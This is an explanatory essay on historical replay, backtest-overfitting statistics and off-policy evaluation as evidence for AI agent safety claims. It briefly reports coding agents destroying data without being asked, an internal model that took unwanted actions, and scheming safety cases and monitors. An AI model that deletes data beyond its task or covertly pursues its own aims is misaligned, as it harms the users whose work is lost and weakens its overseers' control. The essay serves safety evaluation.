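# Historical Replay and Backtesting as Evidence for the Safety of AI Agents

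## What a replay is and what a safety claim needs

Historical replay means testing a new AI agent on records of the past before, or instead of, running it live. The developer puts the new agent into situations that an earlier agent met and looks at what it does. Here, an AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and call online services. Quantitative finance has a much older form of the same test, called a backtest. Before a fund trades on a rule, its analysts compute what the rule would have earned on past prices. Finance also has decades of research on why good backtests are so often followed by bad results, so it is worth reading alongside the newer work on agents.

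Suppose a software company wants to switch its coding agent to a newer model. It has a year of logs containing its engineers' requests, every command the agent ran, what each command returned, the state of the code at the time, and a handful of incident reports. The agent that produced these records is the logging agent, and the newer one is the candidate agent. The company mainly fears that the candidate will destroy data nobody asked it to touch. This happened in April 2026, when Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, lost three months of customer data to a coding agent in nine seconds, as Baba Aissa reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026).

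Testing the candidate on the live systems would answer the question, but could cause the damage the company wants to forecast. So the company uses its logs instead. It can do this in four ways, which differ mainly in how much of the past stays fixed.

### Four ways to use a log

Resampling is the kind of replay that takes the least work. The developer cuts a recorded conversation at some point, keeps everything before the cut (the prefix), deletes the logging agent's next response, and has the candidate agent write a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, do this at OpenAI with ordinary chat traffic. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have a grader (another model with fixed instructions) label the candidate's reply. Because the sample is random,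 the share of bad replies estimates how often the candidate would misbehave on that traffic.

If an agent works in steps, a replay can cut its run at any of them. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) treats a run as a series of thoughts, actions and observations. It cuts each run where the risky element first appears and, in some cases, again just before the agent acts on it. In its smart-home example, the agent has to switch off household devices. The early cut tests whether the model realises that some devices are unsafe to switch off. The late cut tests whether the model, having already fetched a list of devices that includes the refrigerator and the security camera, leaves those two running.

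In resampling, everything before the cut is fixed and only a single response can change. Nobody executes that response. If the candidate writes a command that deletes a directory, the grader reads the command but nothing is deleted. The company learns that the candidate would have tried to delete the directory, but not what it would have done next, such as after an error message. This matters because a good deal of agent misbehaviour presumably starts with an error message.

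To see more than one step, the developer can let the run continue and supply the tool outputs from the record. Calling the real tools again doesn't work, because the calls have side effects and the data they depend on changes. *The Trace Replay Your New Model Cannot Trust*, an engineering blog post, gives the example of a logged call that created an invoice. Repeating the call today creates a duplicate, or fails because someone has since deleted the customer. In *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, Mudasiru (2026) avoids this problem by putting a proxy between the agent and the network. The proxy stores every outside exchange during the original run and later returns the stored responses without making any outgoing connection. This works well for debugging, where the agent repeats the same requests. But a candidate agent may make a request that isn't in the log, and the proxy then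 has no stored response to return.

At that point another model can imitate the tool. Williams and colleagues built such an imitator for OpenAI's internal coding agents and gave it four things to work from:

- the original run, so that an identical call can get the identical result;
- the codebase as it stood at that moment, in a container (a sealed-off copy of a computing environment);
- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
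- read-only access to network services.

If a command needs nothing from outside the codebase, the imitator can run it and return the true result. In this setup, the prefix is fixed, and so are the recorded answers where they exist. The rest of the candidate's run may change, and the answers the imitator makes up may change with it. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less once the candidate has taken a substantially different path.

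The third way is to rebuild the original environment and run the agent in it. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) describes how to do this for programming tasks. The experimenter starts a fresh container, re-executes the logged commands up to a chosen step, and checks that each gives the recorded return code. A different model then receives the message history and continues to the end. Gonuguntla also runs a control arm in which the original model takes over from itself at the same step, because two runs of the same unchanged agent can also diverge. Software suits this method unusually well because, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out, researchers can restore a repository from a saved version and an executable environment, with a provenance that others can audit.

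A rebuilt environment fixes only the starting state and the task, so every later action and observation may change. It lacks whatever the developer did not rebuild, such as the payment provider, the colleague who would have answered a question, or the production database. Environment fidelity is how closely the replayed tools, files and services match the real ones. Achieving fidelity is awkward for the company in the example because the database it is afraid of losing is the one thing it can put in the container only as a copy.

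Finally, the company can rerun cases from its incident reports. OpenAI did this after it paused internal access to a long-running model that had taken unwanted actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. In this kind of replay, a developer can use any of the techniques above, keeping the task and surroundings as close to the original as possible while changing the safeguards or the model. Because the developer picks runs that went wrong, it can't use the results to estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. OpenAI also warns that chance and imperfect reconstruction may lead the model to act differently in a rerun, so a rerun without misbehavior can mean that the danger is gone or only that the dangerous situation didn't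 recur.

These methods also differ in whether the environment responds to what the agent does. An agent's action at one step determines what it sees at the next. A closed-loop test preserves this link. In an open-loop test, the recorded environment carries on as it did originally, whatever the candidate does. Resampling and recorded tool outputs are open-loop. A rebuilt environment is closed-loop for whatever is inside the container. Imitated tools fall between the two, because they respond to the agent's actions, but with a model's guess at what the real tool would return.

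### The backtest and its score

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, define a backtest as a historical simulation of an algorithmic investment strategy. Among other things it yields the series of profits and losses that the strategy would have made. One of their examples is the crossing of moving averages: own a stock whenever its average price over a short recent stretch is above its average over a longer one. Analysts usually condense the resulting profits into the Sharpe ratio, after the economist William Sharpe, which in its annual form is

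$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}$$

where $\mu$ is the average return per period in excess of what a riskless asset such as a government note would have paid, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those excess returns, and $q$ is the number of periods in a year.

In an invented example, a fund tests several pairs of averages on prices from 2015 to 2019, and the pair of 10 and 50 days does best. Its excess return averages 1% a month, with a standard deviation of 4%. The monthly ratio is therefore 0.25, and multiplying by the square root of 12 (about 3.46) gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.87. The fund then runs the same rule on prices from 2020 and 2021. The average excess return falls to 0.2% a month, the standard deviation is still 4%, and the annual Sharpe ratio drops to 0.17. The earlier prices are in-sample data because the fund used them to choose the rule, and the later prices are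 out-of-sample because it did not. Bailey and colleagues call a backtest realistic when its in-sample and out-of-sample results are consistent, so this one would not qualify.

An experiment in the same paper shows how little an in-sample figure can mean. Bailey and colleagues used a random walk to generate 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, so no trading rule could have had any merit. They then searched 8,800 versions of a monthly rule, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that triggered an exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that did not account for the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero.

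Data is out-of-sample only if it played no part in choosing the rule, whatever its dates. Suppose the fund dislikes its result for 2020 and 2021, changes 50 days to 60 and runs the rule again. The fund has now used those two years to choose the rule, so they are in-sample. The same applies to agent logs. If the company's engineers rewrite the candidate's instructions after reading its failures on the November logs, a replay of November with no failures is no longer much of a test.

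### What a safety claim contains

The Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's average excess return by the standard deviation of its returns. Bailey and colleagues caution that the standard deviation can mislead when returns have fat tails, meaning that extreme results are more common than a normal distribution implies. A strategy that earns a little every month but loses everything once in twenty years can have a high Sharpe ratio for the other nineteen. This is a known defect in judging trading rules, and it is more serious in judging an agent's safety, because a safety claim is about those rare, severe failures.

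A safety claim states that a given harm will occur no more often than a specified rate, under specified conditions of use and over a specified period. It belongs at the top of a safety case, a document that engineers in fields such as nuclear power have used for decades. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) cite the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Engineers first identify the hazards, assess them and set an acceptable level of risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the objective must be an outcome. "We replayed a million conversations" describes a process and leaves open whether the agent is safe enough.

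Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, give a worked example that is close to the case here. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, builds robots that work alongside people, and wants a coding agent to write product code. The top claim is that the agent has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Each part of it has a definition:

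| Part of the claim | RobotCorp's version |
|---|---|
| Harm | A loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
| Rate | Less than 1 in 10,000 for the whole deployment |
| Conditions of use | The model version, the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) and the permissions |
| Period | Three months of use, with harm counted over the lifetime of the products |

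Under the last row, the claim covers harm that occurs after the deployment ends, such as an injury caused years later by code the agent wrote in March. The rate applies to the whole deployment, not to each task. If the agent did 10,000 tasks in the three months and the risk were spread evenly over them, the claim would allow about one unacceptable harm in 100 million tasks. One open objection, which Barrett and colleagues list themselves, is that the figure of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation and no stated level of confidence.

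Real safety cases can be vaguer than this invented one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) faults a case from Google DeepMind for setting no quantitative target for reducing risk. The case concerned scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims at odds with its developer's. The review also asks for validity boundaries, meaning the model version, deployment context and capability thresholds beyond which the argument no longer holds. These boundaries matter for replay because, if the company tests the candidate with read-only access to the database and then grants it write access, the replay tested a different system.

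A developer may prefer to make the weaker claim that the candidate is at least as safe as the agent it replaces. Replay suits this comparison because both agents can face the same recorded situations. But Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that the baseline system was often never formally certified. Showing that the candidate is no worse than last year's agent supports a claim about harm only if the developer knows how much harm last year's agent was liable to do, and one year without a disaster is weak evidence of that.

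According to *The Trace Replay Your New Model Cannot Trust*, teams usually change models by running last week's logs through the new model, comparing its outputs with the old model's, and releasing it if the two disagree in less than, say, 3% of cases. That figure doesn't measure harm, since the disagreements could all be harmless rewording or could include a deleted database.

Average scores are poor evidence of safety here, partly because the harm is rare. Suppose the candidate finishes more tasks than its predecessor but wipes a database once in 50,000 tasks. A replay of 1,000 tasks would show no deletion 98 times out of 100, and the candidate would look better. Averages can also hide severe harm, because a thousand bug fixes can easily outweigh one lost database in the score, even though they don't make up for the loss. The agent also changes its surroundings. A small trade hardly moves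 the market, so past prices are a reasonable substitute for the prices the trader would have met, but a coding agent alters the files, permissions and services that it and everyone else will use afterwards. For example, creating a new access key at step 5 harms nobody at the time but may make the deletion at step 60 possible.

A good replay result can mislead about a safety claim in four ways. The first is selection among trials, where a trial is any configuration the developer tests on the historical record. If a developer tries forty combinations of model, instructions and permissions and reports the best one, the reported result is partly luck. When luck accounts for most of the result, this is called backtest overfitting. The second is look-ahead bias, which is error from information that did not exist at the replayed moment. For instance, the candidate's training data may include the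 eventual fix for the bug it now has to find. The third is that the replayed world does not react to the candidate, so it keeps showing the consequences of the logging agent's actions even after the candidate has done something else. The fourth is a regime shift, a change in the process that generates the data, so that the past no longer represents the future. For example, engineers who trust the new agent more may give it harder jobs and wider permissions than any in last year's logs.

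## The mathematics of picking the best of many backtests

Picking the best-scoring of forty configurations favours lucky ones, because unlucky ones rarely come first. The winner's score therefore overstates its true performance on average, even if the developer ran every test honestly. The size of this bias depends mainly on the number of configurations and the noise in each score.

### The best of N worthless strategies

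Suppose $N$ strategies have no merit at all, and the score of each is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the chance that one draw falls below $x$, and $q(x) = 1 - \Phi(x)$ the chance that it lands above. The best score $M$ is below $x$ only if all $N$ draws are, so for small $q$

$$P(M \le x) = \left(1 - q(x)\right)^N \approx e^{-N q(x)}$$

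Now pick the level $a$ that one of the $N$ draws exceeds on average, so that $N q(a) = 1$ and $a = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$. Then pick a step $b$ such that moving up from $a$ to $a + b$ cuts the average number of draws above the level by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72). This gives $a + b = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/(Ne))$. Far out in the tail the number falls roughly exponentially, so at $a + bu$ it is about $e^{-u}$, and

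$$P(M \le a + bu) \approx e^{-e^{-u}}$$

This is the Gumbel distribution, a standard result for the largest of many draws. Its mean is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, $\gamma \approx 0.577$. The average best score is therefore

$$E[M] \approx a + \gamma b$$

Bailey and colleagues use this formula in their paper on financial charlatanism. For ten strategies, $a$ is 1.28, $a + b$ is 1.79 and the average best score is 1.57. With one year of data, the estimated annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so an analyst who tries ten such strategies should expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57. A rule with seven on/off settings has 128 versions, and the average best score for that many is more than 2.6.

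A longer record helps because it makes each score less noisy. Over $y$ years the standard deviation of the estimate shrinks to $1/\sqrt{y}$, and the average best score shrinks with it. Setting that average equal to some target ratio $SR^{*}$ and solving for $y$ gives the minimum backtest length:

$$y_{\min} \approx \left(\frac{E[M]}{SR^{*}}\right)^2$$

For 45 configurations, $a$ is 2.01 and $a + b$ is 2.40, so $E[M]$ is 2.24, which is about $\sqrt{5}$. An analyst who tries 45 independent configurations on five years of data should therefore expect a best in-sample annual Sharpe ratio of 1, even if every strategy's true ratio is zero. With two years of data, seven configurations are enough. The length of data needed to keep the expected best ratio at 1 grows slowly with the number of configurations, because $E[M]$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. For 1,000 configurations, the formula for $E[M]$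 gives a length of only 10.6 years.

For 45 trials on five years of data, the formula puts the average best score at 1, but under the same assumptions the chance that the best score exceeds 1 is about 44%. Raising that chance to 95% takes some 235 trials. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that anyone who goes past 45 trials is "almost guaranteed" to find a strategy with such a score. Their claim that the minimum backtest length is necessary but not sufficient is better supported, since a backtest can exceed it and still be overfit.

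Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) simulated this effect in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, using a program that generates random prices, finds the monthly trading rule that performs best on them, and applies that rule to a second random series. In half of the 400 runs, the program tested 55,000 versions of the rule on ten years of daily prices. Across all the runs, the selected rules' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 in-sample and on zero out-of-sample.

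Optimising a backtest can lead to losses, not just to zero gain. In the simulations in "Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism", the rule that did best in-sample went on to lose money when gains tended to reverse later.

One remedy is to hold back part of the record and test the winner on it. If the analyst fixes the choice first and then runs one test, the held-out score has no selection bias, however many trials came before. Bailey, Ger and colleagues object that this method ignores the number of trials, since someone who tries enough rules will find one that does well on both parts. Their objection applies if the analyst looks at the held-out part repeatedly. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether the analyst used the held-out part once or many times.

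### The probability of backtest overfitting

The minimum backtest length needs normal, independent scores. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, drop both requirements and work from the results of the trials themselves. They define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the configuration with the best in-sample score falls below the median configuration out of sample. Their way of estimating it, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, goes as follows:

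1. Make a table of results with one column per configuration and one row per period.
2. Cut the rows into an even number $S$ of equal blocks.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. Four blocks give 6 choices and sixteen give 12,870.
4. For each choice, treat the chosen half as in-sample and find the configuration that did best on it.
5. Rank that configuration by its score on the other half, from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, and divide the rank by $N + 1$ to get $\omega$.
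6. Compute $\lambda = \ln\left(\omega/(1-\omega)\right)$, which is negative when the configuration landed below the median. The share of choices with $\lambda$ at or below zero is the estimate.

Suppose there are nine configurations and four blocks, A to D. The configuration that performs best on A and B ranks third from the bottom on C and D. Then $\omega$ is 3/10, $\lambda$ is −0.85, and this choice counts towards overfitting. The analyst repeats the exercise with C and D as the in-sample half, then with A and C, and so on through all six choices.

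If the scores are pure noise, the winner's rank on the other half could be anything, so the estimated probability of overfitting should be near one half. Bailey and colleagues tried the method on the random-walk search described earlier, whose best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the estimate was 55%. They then planted a real effect by raising the average return on the first five days of each month. The best rule now had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher, but the estimate fell to 13%, so the method separated two backtests that looked similar. However, their suggested cutoff of 5% would have rejected the rule that exploited a real effect.

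The estimate is too low if the table leaves out failed trials. It is also too low if the table is padded with configurations that had no chance of performing well, because the winner then easily beats the median. The estimate only compares configurations with one another. If all of them are equally good, the winner's later rank is arbitrary and the estimate is high, even though any of them would have been a fine choice.

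Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, raise two further problems. In many of the splits, the winner is chosen on later data and tested on earlier data. The splits also share most of their blocks, so all 12,870 together hold far less information than the same number of independent splits would. The first problem matters less for replayed agent tasks if the tasks are separate from one another, because the rows can then be batches of tasks rather than periods of time.

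### Three corrections to the winner's score

The deflated Sharpe ratio, from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, raises the bar that the winner has to clear. The bar is the score that luck alone would be expected to give the best of $N$ trials, scaled by how widely the trials' scores vary:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\; E[M]$$

where $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials. The deflated ratio is then

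$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR} - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,\widehat{SR} + \frac{k-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right)$$

with $\widehat{SR}$ the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, $T$ the number of periods, $s$ the skewness of its returns and $k$ their kurtosis, a measure of how fat the tails are. For a profitable strategy, occasional large losses and fat tails enlarge the denominator, so the same Sharpe ratio counts for less. The usual pass mark is 0.95. A single hypothesis, fixed in advance, faces no bar above zero.

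The econometrician Halbert White's Reality Check simulates the effect of luck instead of calculating it from a formula. In the version that Koshiyama and Firoozye describe, the analyst first measures how far each strategy beat a benchmark. The analyst then draws periods at random from the record, with replacement, to make an artificial record of the same length, recomputes every strategy's margin, and subtracts its original margin, which leaves only noise. The largest remainder is the best strategy's margin from luck alone in that artificial record. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial records whose largest remainder exceeds the largest original margin. The analyst uses the same redrawn periods for every strategy, so strategies that rise and fall together in the real record also do so in the artificial ones.

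The Harvey and Liu haircut translates the correction back into a smaller Sharpe ratio. It starts from the p-value $p_S$ that the winner would have if it were the only strategy tested. With $N$ independent trials, the chance that at least one worthless strategy does this well is

$$p_M = 1 - (1 - p_S)^N$$

The analyst then finds the Sharpe ratio that would have produced $p_M$ in a single test. In Harvey and Liu's example, a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years of monthly returns, which gives a $p_S$ of 0.0008. If it was the best of 200 trials, $p_M$ is 0.15 and the ratio drops to 0.32, a cut of about 60%. The common rule of thumb in finance is to halve every backtested Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu think this is a serious mistake because weak results deserve a far larger cut than strong ones. With 50 trials, the adjustment halves one published strategy's ratio of 0.43,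 but it cuts the 0.78 ratio of another strategy with a longer record by only 8%.

The methods differ a good deal in what they require the analyst to know:

| Method | Needed about the trials | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum backtest length | Their number | Independent trials with normal returns |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | Results of every trial, period by period | Halves of the record are comparable with each other and with the future |
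| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Their number and the variance of their scores | Trials are interchangeable draws |
| Reality Check | Results of every trial, period by period | Redrawn periods reproduce the noise in the record |
| Haircut | Their number, including other people's trials | Independence in the simple version, a model of past results in the full one |

In finance, researchers often have to guess the number of trials. Harvey and Liu cite at least 316 published factors that had been tested as explanations of stock returns, and nobody knows how many more were tested but never published. A company replaying its own logs, by contrast, can count the trials it runs.

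### Twenty agents on the same 500 tasks

The same mathematics applies when a backtest measures safety instead of profit. Suppose the software company replays the same 500 tasks with each of 20 configurations of its coding agent, and every configuration has a true violation rate of 2%, where a violation might be deleting a file the task did not call for. Each should show about 10 violations, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If violations are independent across configurations, the lowest of the 20 binomial counts averages 4.7. If the company picks the configuration with the lowest count, it would on average report a rate of 0.9% and then see 2% in use.

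An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this. When a configuration has 4 or fewer violations in 500 tasks, its one-sided 95% upper limit falls below the true rate of 2%. This happens to any given configuration less than 3% of the time, within the 5% that the limit allows, but to the best of the 20 in 43% of such searches.

The formula for $p_M$ applies here unchanged. A company that tests a single configuration and sees 4 violations has reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 2% ($p_S = 0.028$). If that configuration was the best of 20, $p_M$ is 0.43 and the result is no longer evidence of a rate below 2%. To reach the 5% level with 20 trials, the best configuration could have at most 1 violation, since 2 would just miss it.

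Harvey and Liu distinguish corrections that try to prevent even one false discovery from milder ones that limit the share of discoveries that are false. They recommend the milder kind for investors, who hold many strategies and can tolerate some that don't work, and think the strict kind suits a space mission, where the failure of one part is catastrophic. The strict kind is also the better fit for a company about to give a single agent write access to its database, because one bad choice could do serious harm.

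Testing on more tasks reduces the bias, as using more years of data does in finance. With 5,000 tasks instead of 500, the best of the 20 configurations would show a violation rate of about 1.6%. The company could also run the chosen configuration once on 500 tasks that played no part in the choice, which should produce about 10 violations again. If the company chooses by tasks completed and counts violations only afterwards, the count is biased only to the extent that task completion and violations are related.

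Selection bias matters less for the rarest harms, such as a database deletion that happens once in 50,000 tasks. Almost every configuration will record zero deletions in 500 tasks, so none will stand out as the best by luck.

### What counts as a trial for an agent

The corrections are only as good as the count, and for agents it is easy to count too few. Anything whose result could have become the reported one belongs in it:

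- every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that the developer replayed before choosing one;
- every rewording of the agent's instructions, including small fixes made after reading failures;
- every threshold tried for a monitor, such as the suspicion score above which it blocks a command;
- every grader, because a more lenient one lowers the violation count without any change in the agent;
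- every rerun, if the developer repeats an unlucky result and keeps the better one.

These multiply. Four checkpoints, five prompts and three thresholds make 60 configurations before anyone has changed the grader.

Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts who look at the same data should count one another's trials as well as their own, and they leave the question open. Three teams in a company that all tune agents on the November logs face this question. When an automated search improves a strategy step by step, Bailey and colleagues recommend including only the end point of each search in their table, because the intermediate steps would act as padding. That makes sense for a method based on ranks, but for a violation count it seems safer to include every step at which the developer could have stopped and reported the result.

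Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, takes the strict view and has software record every strategy tested in a ledger. A language model, GPT-4.1, generated trading strategies for 453 large US stocks and could act only through a fixed set of tools. The search used results from 2017 to 2021, with 2022 to 2025 withheld. The model proposed 100 strategies, 99 of them valid, and the ledger held 102 trials including the reference strategies.

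The best strategy bet against recent price moves and had an in-sample Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. After 102 trials the bar was 1.21, and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the required 0.95. On the hidden years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% over those four years, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%. The best strategy from a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, fell from a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in-sample to −0.33 on the hidden years.

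The estimated probability of backtest overfitting was only 1%, so it gave no warning of the collapse. Most of the other strategies lost money in both halves of each split, so the winner kept its high rank. In a separate experiment on exchange-traded funds, the estimate was 80%, and the winner later lost money. The failure in the first case matters more for safety, because an agent can reliably be the least dangerous of a bad set, and a method based on ranks will not reveal that the whole set is bad.

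Failing the corrected test is weak evidence that a strategy is worthless. Gencay repeated the search five times with 18 trials each. All five winners made money in the hidden years, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but none passed the corrected test. Even without any correction, it takes about eleven years of data to distinguish a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from zero.

Gencay also found that correcting for the number of trials does not catch leaked information. Gencay planted a strategy that could see the next day's return, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in-sample, 51.5 on the hidden years and a deflated ratio of 1.00, the highest possible. It passed because the correction tests only whether a score is too high to be luck. Testing on the hidden years did not expose the leak either, because the leak was present there too. Gencay deliberately made the leak extreme enough for any analyst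 to notice, but a small one would pass the same checks with a believable score. Only the restriction on tools, which kept future data out of the model's reach, prevented this kind of leak.

Gencay suggests using the same method for coding agents, by scoring the final agent on held-out tasks and interpreting that score in light of how many candidates were tried on the visible tasks. Gencay did not test the method outside finance.

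### When the trials are correlated

Critics usually call these corrections too harsh because real trials are rarely independent. For example, twenty prompts that differ by a sentence are not twenty separate draws. Bailey and colleagues agree, and for that reason call the minimum backtest length quite conservative. Koshiyama and Firoozye add that corrections built for the worst case lose a lot of statistical power, so they often reject strategies that work.

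The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose every pair of configurations has correlation $\rho$ in its scores. Each score is then a shared part, which is the same for all of them, plus a part of its own. The shared part cannot help one configuration beat another, so only the rest contributes to the winner's lead, and

$$E[M_\rho] = \sqrt{1-\rho}\;E[M]$$

With a correlation of 0.75, the winner's average advantage is half as large. In the example of 20 agents, the best would show about 7 violations instead of 5, or 1.4%, which is roughly what the best of three or four independent configurations would show. Correcting the company's result as if it had tried 20 independent configurations would be too harsh, but the reported 1.4% is still well below the true 2%.

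Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the effective number of trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many independent patterns account for most of the variation among the trials. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, do something similar with the settings that a search has tried, for a commercial backtesting platform. Prompts have no natural numerical settings, so for agents the analysis would have to use the results on each task. The Reality Check needs no such estimate. The company can redraw the 500 tasks with replacement and use the same redrawn tasks for all 20 configurations, which preserves the correlation between their results.

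Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, offer a cruder check that doesn't require knowing how many trials were run. They found that the Sharpe ratio varied erratically between neighbouring settings of a trading rule on a random walk, but changed smoothly on a series with a real pattern. By the same reasoning, if one prompt lowers an agent's violation rate to 0.9% while near-identical wordings leave it at 2%, the developer should suspect that the lower rate is due to luck.

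A developer who claims that 60 trials amounted to only five benefits from the smaller number, and an outsider needs the results of all 60 to check the claim. The corrections also work much better where their assumptions hold. In simulated markets with known answers, Santoni and colleagues found that the deflated Sharpe ratio ranked a real strategy above a lucky one about 99% of the time. On real prices, the composite score they built from that ratio and four other checks had no significant relation to later performance.

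## What logs can say about an agent that would have acted differently

Suppose engineers at the software company asked the logging agent to free up disk space 1,000 times. In 900 cases, the agent listed the largest directories and asked which ones to delete. In the other 100, it deleted what looked unnecessary without asking, and four of those deletions destroyed something an engineer needed. The logging agent's harm rate was 0.4%. The candidate agent deletes without asking half the time, so its harm rate will be different, and we can't find it by counting the harms in the log.

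In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) describe the same problem in the system that places ads on Bing's search pages. They wanted to know how the system would have performed in a past period if a different model had scored the ads. But the log contained only clicks on the ads that people had seen.

In symbols, let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen and done before step $t$. Let $\pi_L(a \mid h_t)$ and $\pi_C(a \mid h_t)$ be the probabilities that the logging agent and the candidate agent take action $a$ next. Let $H(\tau)$ be 1 if a complete run $\tau$ causes the harm in question and 0 if it doesn't. The company wants

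$$J(\pi_C) = E_{\tau \sim \pi_C}\left[H(\tau)\right]$$

which is the share of runs that would cause harm if the candidate chose every action. The average over the log estimates $J(\pi_L)$ instead. Researchers call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and they call the attempt to get from one policy's log to another policy's results off-policy evaluation.

### When a log is enough

Sometimes the company can test the new system by running it on old inputs. According to Bottou and colleagues, the tester must know every causal link between the thing that changes and the thing being measured. An image classifier meets this condition because the tester has the stored images and their correct labels, and so can calculate the errors of any new classifier. Resampling a chat reply also meets it if the harm is a property of the text, such as instructions for making a weapon, and the grader recognises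 it reliably. The disk-space case does not meet it, because whether a deletion destroys something depends on what was on the disk, and the tester cannot calculate whether the engineer would have objected.

Comparing groups within the log is risky because the groups may have faced cases of different difficulty. Bottou and colleagues describe a study of two kidney stone treatments, in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who were easier to treat. If the company's engineers give a new model only the easy jobs, it will look safer in the logs for the same reason.

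*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves that a small experiment can remove this bias for single replies. The developer reruns every model on stored requests to get its outputs, and randomly assigns models to some users to learn how people score such outputs. Together these are enough to estimate each model's average score, and the large log of use by people who chose their own model only makes the estimate more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis tested their estimators on partly synthetic data with a known answer and on stored outputs for summarisation and coding, but not on a live service. The result does not hold for longer conversations, because the user's hidden traits then influence what the model writes next.

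### Keeping only the matching cases

If the logging system chose at random, a simple method can test a new agent on the log without a model of the world. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used it in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* to test rules for picking the main story on Yahoo's front page. For each visit, the logging system had picked one of $K$ articles, each with probability $1/K$, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. To test a new rule, the analyst goes through the log one visit at a time and checks which article the rule would have shown. The analyst keeps the visit and its outcome if that is the article the visitor saw, and discards them otherwise.

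The result is unbiased because a match has probability $1/K$ whoever the visitor is and whatever the new rule prefers. The matches are therefore a fair sample of all visits, and in each of them the recorded outcome followed the new rule's own choice. Writing $x$ for the visitor, $a$ for the logged article, $r$ for the logged outcome and $r_{\pi(x)}$ for the outcome of the new rule's choice,

$$\frac{E\left[\mathbf{1}\{a = \pi(x)\}\, r\right]}{P(a = \pi(x))} = \frac{\frac{1}{K}E[r_{\pi(x)}]}{\frac{1}{K}} = E[r_{\pi(x)}]$$

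This method discards most of the data. With about 20 articles to choose from, Li and colleagues kept about one visit in 20 from a log of 40 million events. They compared the estimates with live traffic from another group of visitors, who had been served by the tested rule over the same ten days, and the daily click rates were very close. To get this match, they had to count one visitor's repeated views of an article as a single view, since people who keep seeing the same story may become less likely to click. So an earlier action changed the response to a later one, even on a news page.

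In a further test on rules that kept learning as they ran, the ratio of estimated to live click rates varied from day to day, partly because editors sometimes forced a story onto the page without logging it. The ratio varied in nearly the same way for each rule, so the method still ranked the rules reliably. But it could no longer give their exact click rates, and a safety claim needs the exact rate.

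Nobody would let a coding agent choose at random between asking first and deleting just to get a cleaner log. Li and colleagues concede that uniformly random choices may be unrealistic where mistakes do serious harm. Their method also works with any randomised logging policy, though it then discards more data, and most language models already choose their words partly at random. So the useful question is how to use a log when the probability of each choice is known but the probabilities are unequal.

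### Importance weighting and overlap

Importance weighting keeps every case and counts it more or less heavily. The weight is the candidate's probability of the logged action divided by the logging agent's:

$$w = \frac{\pi_C(a \mid h)}{\pi_L(a \mid h)}, \qquad \hat J(\pi_C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i H_i$$

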